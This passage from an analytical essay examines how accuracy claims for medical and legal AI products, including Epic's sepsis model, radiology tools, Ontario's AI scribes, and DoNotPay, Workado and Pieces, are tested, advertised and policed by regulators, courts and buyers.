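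Epic's figures were higher partly because it had defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which would not help that doctor. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful. Thomson Reuters and the Stanford researchers disagreed in a similar way about what counts as an error in legal research, and in both cases the vendor's measure produced the better score.

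In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's objection that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low and had not tuned the model as a hospital should. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The objection also does not explain the low AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed, but the researchers had cited the same 183 patients as evidence of how little the model added.

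Epic also told Becker's that sepsis mortality had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health and by 7% at Yale after the model was introduced. Saving lives matters more than a high AUC, but these declines do not show that the model caused them, because a hospital that installs an alarm may also train its staff and change how they respond.

Nurses and doctors noticed the false alarms without needing a study. A doctor told MedCity News (2021) that one patient with lung disease set off the warning two or three times a day because he was short of breath and had a fast heart rate. The doctor thought such warnings made nurses worry that they were failing their patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan had paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the pandemic, after nurses complained. Missed cases were much harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen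 when a model fails to warn.

### The revised model

The 2021 figures are for a model that Epic has since replaced. Epic released a second version in 2022 and recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. The company also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

Wong and Singh, who had worked on the Michigan study, joined other researchers to test the new version at four health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. Epic had told the researchers in an online meeting that its own tests gave 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figures were close to what outsiders found.

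Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the version without local training at three other hospitals in that area. The results below use similar definitions of sepsis, but each team chose its own alert threshold.

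| Test of the revised model | Visits or stays | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new model is clearly better at ranking patients, but most of its alerts are still false, partly because sepsis is uncommon. If 3 in 100 patients have it, a model that catches two of the three and wrongly flags 10% of the other 97 will raise about ten false alarms.

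Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual scoring method also makes such models look better than they are. It judges each stay by the patient's highest score, although staff may receive many alerts in that time. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, because an early false alert could silence a later, correct one. The other two teams also scored individual predictions, but their AUCs were much higher, at least 0.75 for predictions up to 12 hours ahead. The low figures may therefore be partly due to the lack of local training or to Tuttle and colleagues' particular method.

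Wong and colleagues also had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because Epic advises against relying on first-hour scores without a blood count. Staff in their test could see the alerts, so a warning may have prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders then helped the patient count as a sepsis case. The other two teams avoided this problem by hiding the alerts from staff. None of the three tests measured whether the new model saves lives.

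Many hospitals were slow to switch to the better version. In May 2025, two and a half years after the new version's release, Epic reported that 78 organisations were using it and 125 were still using the original. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the new version, but more than 100 still had the old one. The work needed to train the model locally may explain some of the delay. Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train it on about 250,000 visits.

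Published criticism seems a more likely cause of the revision than competition. The new version came little more than a year after the Michigan study and STAT's reporting, and it addressed specific faults they had identified. Other researchers had reported better results with their own sepsis models, and Wong and colleagues say some of these generally outperform even Epic's new version. Yet hospitals kept using the alarm that came with their records system. Competition may be increasing. STAT reported in May 2026 that start-ups were testing sepsis models in hospitals and that one of them, Bayesian Health, had obtained clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

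### What raised the share of radiology products with evidence

A review of the whole radiology market gives a better idea than any single model of how common it is to sell first and publish evidence later. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) listed 100 AI products from 54 vendors that carried the CE mark, which a medical device needs before it can be sold in the European Union. They found no peer-reviewed evidence of effectiveness for 64 of them.

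A follow-up by Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), also titled *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, covered 173 products on the market in March 2023.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products with any peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Same measure, for the 85 products in both reviews | 39% | 81% |
| Products with evidence on diagnosis by doctors, treatment, patients' health or costs | 18% | 31% |
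| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |

The last row compares the papers in the first review with those added by the second, and the small fall could be due to chance. These figures count papers, so they do not show whether the products became more accurate. A product counts as having evidence even if its only study is small and unfavourable.

Part of the increase is due to time, because studies take years and a product that has one published paper will always have one. But the 88 products new to the second review were also more likely to have a paper than products on the market in 2020. About 45 of them, or 51%, had one, as calculated from the published percentages. The removal of discontinued products made little difference, because 39% of the 85 that remained already had a paper in 2020.

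Stricter regulation may have contributed. The EU's newer rules for medical devices require more clinical evidence before certification and continued monitoring afterwards. The number of new products fell from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and four in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues attribute the fall partly to these rules and partly to investors losing interest in a crowded market. The evidence vendors submit for certification is not public, so the rules do not directly require a published paper. But a vendor that has already paid for a study can publish it at little extra cost.

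Buyers and competitors could have had the same effect. Hospitals doubted the products' clinical value, and peer-reviewed papers were often the only evidence they could read, so a vendor with a good study had reason to publish it. This fits Grossman's theory of disclosure, although a third of the products still had no paper in 2023. Antonissen and colleagues did not test which cause mattered most. Comparing products certified under the old and new rules would help separate the effect of regulation from that of time on the market. Sales figures could show whether hospitals preferred products with evidence.

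Vendors still produced or supported more than half of the newer papers, which leaves room for selective publication. Independent evidence was also scarce for tools that detect broken bones. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* found independent, peer-reviewed publications for only seven of 21 products, and none of those publications showed that patients recovered faster or needed fewer hospital visits.

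### How Ontario chose its AI note-takers

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the medical note. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors that doctors and other health professionals could buy scribes from. The Auditor General of Ontario examined the selection in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

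| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| All criteria | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points for approval and had no minimum to meet on accuracy. It could score zero for accuracy, lose another 139 points elsewhere and still be approved. A vendor with no points for presence in Ontario would have needed a perfect score on everything else. The average approved vendor would have gained only eight points by making its notes flawless.

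To score accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two simulated conversations, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. The notes from all 20 approved vendors contained errors. Twelve vendors' notes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine vendors' notes contained invented information, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses when the recording did not mention masses. Seventeen vendors' notes left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two cases.

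Two recordings are too few to rank the vendors or estimate how often their products make mistakes in ordinary use. The test may also have made the products look more accurate than they are. The vendors processed the recordings on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight, saying that its mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, "to ensure security and privacy controls are emphasized", but did not specifically promise one for accuracy. Health professionals made the final choice, and could pick any of the 20 approved vendors or buy from others. A doctor who has just seen the patient is well placed to notice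 a wrong drug in the note, if they read it. OntarioMD, which advised on the purchase, told doctors to review every note, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had.

### Outcomes, regulators and buyers

Medical researchers can test a product on far more cases than legal researchers can. The Stanford team wrote 202 legal questions and graded the answers by hand, while the Michigan team used the hospital's records to score more than 38,000 stays. A hospital can also run such a test with data it already has. Few lawyers have similar data, because a court's decision rarely shows which precedent the losing side overlooked.

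Outcome data do not settle every dispute about scoring, however. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients. Depending on the definition, the share with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the model's AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. A vendor could choose the most favourable definition without misreporting anything. Many hospitals also adopt prediction tools without testing them locally, so they may not examine the outcome data they have.

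Regulators review some medical products before sale, but not legal research tools. However, the FDA did not review Epic's original sepsis model before its release, and many radiology products were certified in Europe even though buyers could not read the supporting evidence. In April 2025, England's health service told hospitals and health professionals to use only AI scribes registered as medical devices, and it required vendors to meet clinical standards. Approval can set a minimum standard, but it does not show which of two approved products makes fewer mistakes. Regulators can also act against misleading advertising, as Texas did against the medical AI vendor Pieces.

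The person who sees a medical tool's errors often has no say in buying it. Large law firms have the same problem, but a lawyer in a small practice usually chooses the research service and can cancel it. A nurse who receives false sepsis alarms all day can only complain, and the hospital may have other reasons to keep the alarm. Federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, and Epic paid some hospitals for adopting its technology. Nurses' complaints did lead Michigan to pause the alerts, so information from users can reach the buyer. This is most likely when the error is a false alarm, because neither nurses nor purchasing staff can see an alert that the tool failed to send.

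## Legal action by regulators and rivals over accuracy claims

American law forbids vendors of legal research tools from deceiving customers about their products' accuracy, though it does not set a minimum accuracy. A government agency or a competitor can challenge an accuracy claim even if no customer has noticed an error. In principle, this could make up for buyers' difficulty in judging quality.

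### Who has to prove what

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. The FTC expects a company to have good evidence for a factual claim before making it.

Competitors, but not customers, can sue over false or misleading advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers claims about the seller's own products or anyone else's. A competitor generally has to show that the claim is false or misleading, that it matters to buyers, and that it has caused harm or probably will.

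If a vendor advertises 95% accuracy without testing its product, the FTC can act even if the true figure is 96%, because the vendor had no basis for the claim. A competitor that sued would have to write test questions, pay lawyers to grade the answers, and show that the product fell short. FTC action is therefore better suited to products whose quality is expensive to measure. But a competitor is more likely to notice the claim, because it sees the vendor's advertisements every week and the FTC has to watch most of the economy.

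### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold American consumers a subscription to a chatbot that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The chatbot would supposedly write demand letters, prepare lawsuits for small claims court, and check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. The customers were not lawyers, but the FTC's case against DoNotPay shows what evidence the agency wants to support a claim about professional work.

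The FTC's *Complaint* against DoNotPay, issued in January 2025, alleges that the company never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of most of the legal documents and advice, and it had not hired lawyers to do so. When an assault victim wanted to sue, the chatbot asked only for a short phrase about the incident. It produced a half-page letter that described the incident in a phrase, demanded money and warned that a court judgment could be costly. DoNotPay's website also displayed praise that it credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their own work.

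Customers could see some of these faults, and subscribers complained that documents were unfit for use. In January 2022 DoNotPay's chief executive promised another regulator, the State Bar of California, that the company would stop using the "robot lawyer" claim. In June 2023 the company told the bar that it had removed the phrase from its website and social media, but it continued to use the phrase.

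The FTC's *Decision and Order* required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to email everyone who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, the company may not claim that any of its online services performs like a professional unless it has competent evidence. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Two advocacy groups wanted the FTC to go further. One asked for warnings about possible inaccuracies in the legal advice, and the other asked for audits before and after release. The FTC refused both requests in its replies, published as *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025). It reasoned that the company would already need evidence for any claim about performance. DoNotPay can therefore comply by testing its service properly or by no longer comparing it to a lawyer, which costs much less.

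### Workado's 98% claim

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale, sold a program meant to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text. It aimed the program mainly at advertisers, marketers, students and other writers, and claimed it was 98.3% accurate.

Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying model, according to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from the students' results on academic text, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also published results for non-academic text.

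| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy that Workado advertised | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on non-academic text by people and AI | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model caught | 53.2% |

An FTC press release described 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose text, but the complaint shows that this was only the share of AI-written text the model caught. The model did better on human writing, correctly clearing about 96% of it if the students tested equal numbers of human and AI texts and both figures came from the same test. Most of its errors would then have been missed AI texts, not false accusations against human writers. Even a regulator acting against a misleading figure can obscure a product's accuracy by reducing it to one number.

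Workado told customers that its detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. They therefore had little reason to look for the students' thesis about academic abstracts, although they could have found its results online.

Workado paid no money in its settlement with the FTC. The *Decision and Order* (2025) requires the company to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and it also required Workado to email its subscribers about the settlement. Workado must keep detailed records of any tests it relies on, such as the data, the reasons for choosing a particular measure, and the steps it took to keep training material out of the test. It must also be able to explain why the test data suit the way customers are expected to use the product.

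An outside expert would ask for the same information about any vendor's accuracy figure, including Thomson Reuters's 90%. The order lets the FTC inspect the records but doesn't require Workado to publish them. Like DoNotPay, Workado neither admitted nor denied the charges. The FTC voted 3–0 to approve the final order.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a tool that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, which is the same proportion.

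It would be very hard to prove by reading summaries that fewer than 1 in 100,000 contain severe errors. To be 95% confident, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for 12 people. The company could instead count the errors that doctors reported, but it would miss any that they overlooked.

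The rate is also unclear without a unit and a definition of "severe". Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate applied to summaries, fewer than 54 would contain a severe error. If it applied to individual statements, and each summary contained 20, there could be up to 1,080 severe errors. A hospital comparing Pieces with a competitor would need to know which unit the company meant.

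Texas investigated the company under the state's deceptive practices law. The Office of the Texas Attorney General (2024) announced that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The announcement contains no error rate from the investigation, so readers cannot tell whether the true rate was slightly or much higher than advertised.

Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it "has accurately set forth its hallucination rate" and complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. Pieces had not published enough information for outsiders to settle the disagreement.

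Pieces's settlement with the Texas Attorney General's Office lasts five years. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that if Pieces advertises a measure of its product's output, it must either disclose what the measure means and how the company calculated it or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and how misuse could harm patients.

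These terms are more useful to buyers than the FTC's because Pieces must either show them how it calculated an accuracy figure or have an outsider confirm it. DoNotPay and Workado need evidence but don't have to disclose it. All three companies can avoid these requirements by not advertising a figure.

### Small penalties

The official documents contain no estimate of what the companies earned from their claims, but the companies' prices and fundraising give a rough idea of the money at stake.

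| Company | Payment | Prices or funds raised |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | $193,000 | At times $36 per subscriber every two months; more than $25 million raised from investors |
| Workado | None | $49 per subscriber each month, for about a year |
| Pieces | None | $25 million raised in September 2024 |

DoNotPay's payment was less than 1% of the money Techdirt reported it had raised from investors. At $36 every two months, about 900 subscribers would have covered the payment in a year. A vendor that expected a 10% chance of such a penalty would face an average cost of $19,300, or a year's fees from about 90 subscribers. An exaggerated claim that attracted more subscribers than that could still be profitable, depending on legal fees and damage to the company's reputation.

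The penalties are small partly because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. Once a company is under an order, the FTC can seek penalties for breaking it, which makes a second offence much riskier. Privacy World's *texas attorney general settles with healthcare ai firm over false claims* (2024) reports that Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, but the total depends on what counts as a violation. If a court had counted one violation for each of the four hospitals, the maximum would have been $40,000.

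Investors continued to back Pieces. The company filed its agreement with Texas in court in late August 2024 (Rangel, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, 2024). It announced $25 million in new funding in September, a few days before the attorney general publicised the settlement. One of the investors was Children's Health, a Dallas hospital system that used the product (Healthcare Innovation, *Children's Health Among Participants in Pieces' $25M Funding Round*, 2024). Children's Health may have been happy with the summaries it had seen, but as an investor it also had a reason not to publicise any errors. A year later, Smarter Technologies announced that it had bought Pieces (SmarterDx, 2025).

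### Lawsuits between rivals

A competitor has more to gain than a regulator from stopping a vendor's false claim, but it may find the case much harder to win. Johnson & Johnson advertised a study purportedly showing that patients prescribed its prostate cancer drug had about half the risk of death of those prescribed Bayer's. Bayer sued under the Lanham Act, alleging that the study's method was severely flawed. *Bayer can't enjoin J&J's cancer superiority claims by showing methodological disputes* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal court in New York refused to order Johnson & Johnson to stop the advertising while the case continued. Bayer may still win, but the ruling suggests that a company can't quickly stop a competitor's advertising just by pointing out weaknesses in the study behind it.

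An AI vendor that challenged a rival's accuracy figure could also have difficulty proving it false. The Stanford test does not prove that Thomson Reuters's 90% figure was false, because the company used different questions and graded the answers differently. A competitor would need to get access to the company's internal test or repeat it.

Companies can also use the Lanham Act to sue rivals that publicise their errors. DoubleVerify sells technology meant to detect fake visitors to online advertisements. It sued a competitor over a report that criticised its detection, after the *Wall Street Journal* had written that DoubleVerify regularly missed nonhuman traffic. DoubleVerify alleged that the report presented 115 screenshots as examples of its customers' advertisements, but that at least 62 had no apparent connection to those customers. According to *despite some skepticism, court mostly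 allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026), the court let most of the claims go ahead.

If the allegation about the screenshots is true, such a suit could make comparisons more reliable. But fear of a lawsuit may deter a company from publishing a sound test of a competitor's product. University researchers face less risk under the Lanham Act because an academic paper is not normally advertising. LexisNexis could face more risk than the Stanford team if it misreported the same results in its marketing.

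The best-known recent dispute between medical AI rivals was mainly about matters other than accuracy. In June 2025, OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' medical questions, sued Doximity, an online network for doctors with its own AI tools. It accused Doximity of targeting its "crown jewel" source code, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. Doximity replied that OpenEvidence was trying to suppress fair competition through the courts. That November, two competitors accused OpenEvidence of "deceit, harassment and defamation".

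OpenEvidence had also sued Pathway Medical over trade secrets. It dropped that suit after Doximity bought Pathway, but planned to pursue the allegations in its other litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity have since settled. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) describes a dispute over corporate espionage, people impersonating doctors, and harassment. Those accusations concern how the companies obtained information and treated each other, so even a court ruling on them would not have established which product gave doctors more accurate answers.

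Trade secret suits could discourage vendors from testing each other's products. A vendor that opens an account to look for errors in a rival's product risks being accused of trying to steal trade secrets. Courts have to protect companies from real theft, but if competitors are afraid to run these tests, customers lose a potential source of information about accuracy.

### Why the publishers may prefer not to sue

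LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each have the money and expertise to challenge the other's claims about AI accuracy, but there is no well-known case of either doing so in court or before the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own review body.

LexisNexis advertised Shepard's as "3x more accurate" than KeyCite when it had only counted symbols. Thomson Reuters could challenge the advertisement by arguing that such a count cannot support a claim about accuracy, which would be easier than proving that KeyCite is the more accurate citator.

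But each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant internal documents from the other. Thomson Reuters might have to hand over its own records of mistakes in KeyCite, where Hellyer had found many. LexisNexis would run a similar risk if it sued over the 90% figure, because it has its own unpublished analysis of Lexis+ AI. Even the winner could face embarrassing headlines about its error rate.

The wording of many claims also makes a suit difficult. Courts usually treat a general boast, such as Westlaw's "unmatched accuracy", as an opinion that buyers know not to take literally. LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free citations was more specific, but the company had narrowed it to linked citations. Thomson Reuters warned users about occasional inaccuracies, so it could argue that lawyers knew about them. Both publishers also replace their products so often that a court might rule on a version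 that is no longer sold.

These are plausible reasons, but neither publisher has explained its decision. The publishers may also have settled some complaints privately, so an advertisement could have changed without customers learning why.

### Better products or more careful claims

The three government cases changed what companies could say, but none of the settlements required a more accurate product. The official documents contain no before-and-after tests showing an improvement. The 1975 law book guides likewise covered how publishers described their books but not how often the books misstated the law.

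Restricting false claims can help an accurate vendor. Suppose one vendor tests its tool and advertises 85% accuracy, while a competitor that has never tested its own advertises 98%. Buyers who believe both figures will choose the competitor, so the vendor that paid for testing will lose customers by publishing the result. If the FTC makes the competitor withdraw its figure, only the honest vendor will have an accuracy figure to advertise. Buyers may then ask why the competitor has none, which would give both vendors a reason to test and improve their products.

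Whether this happens depends on how buyers react to the missing figure. The competitor can replace "98% accurate" with "trusted answers from verified sources", which may sound just as reassuring and requires no accuracy test. Jin and colleagues' laboratory results suggest that many buyers would not be suspicious enough of the omission. The FTC can make a company stop using a false figure, but it did not require any of these companies to publish a true one.

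Specific claims are also easier for outsiders to check. A lawyer who reads "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" can follow the links to see whether the documents exist, but it is much less clear what would disprove "verified and traceable". If vendors respond to legal risk by making vaguer claims, their advertising will be less misleading but also less useful for comparing products.

Regulators could reduce this problem by judging the overall impression an advertisement gives as well as its numbers. The FTC did this to some extent in the DoNotPay case, since "robot lawyer" compares the product to a professional without stating a measured rate. But the FTC has a practical reason to concentrate on claims with a number or an obvious meaning, because it can more easily prove that they are unsupported.

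### The accuracy declaration in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires vendors of "high-risk" systems to state each system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for the organisations that use it. They must do so whether or not they advertise an accuracy figure.

The high-risk category includes AI intended to help judges research and interpret the law, and AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval. It does not generally include research tools for law firms. A vendor could therefore have to declare the accuracy of a tool it offers to courts but not of a similar tool it sells to law firms.

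The original text set a start date of 2 August 2026 for AI used in settings such as courts and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

A vendor could still declare a figure that makes its product look more accurate than it is, because the Act does not itself set a single test for each kind of system. The vendor of a sepsis alarm, for example, could choose the definition of sepsis that gave the best score. But a hospital that knew the vendor's figure and definition could repeat the calculation on its own patients.
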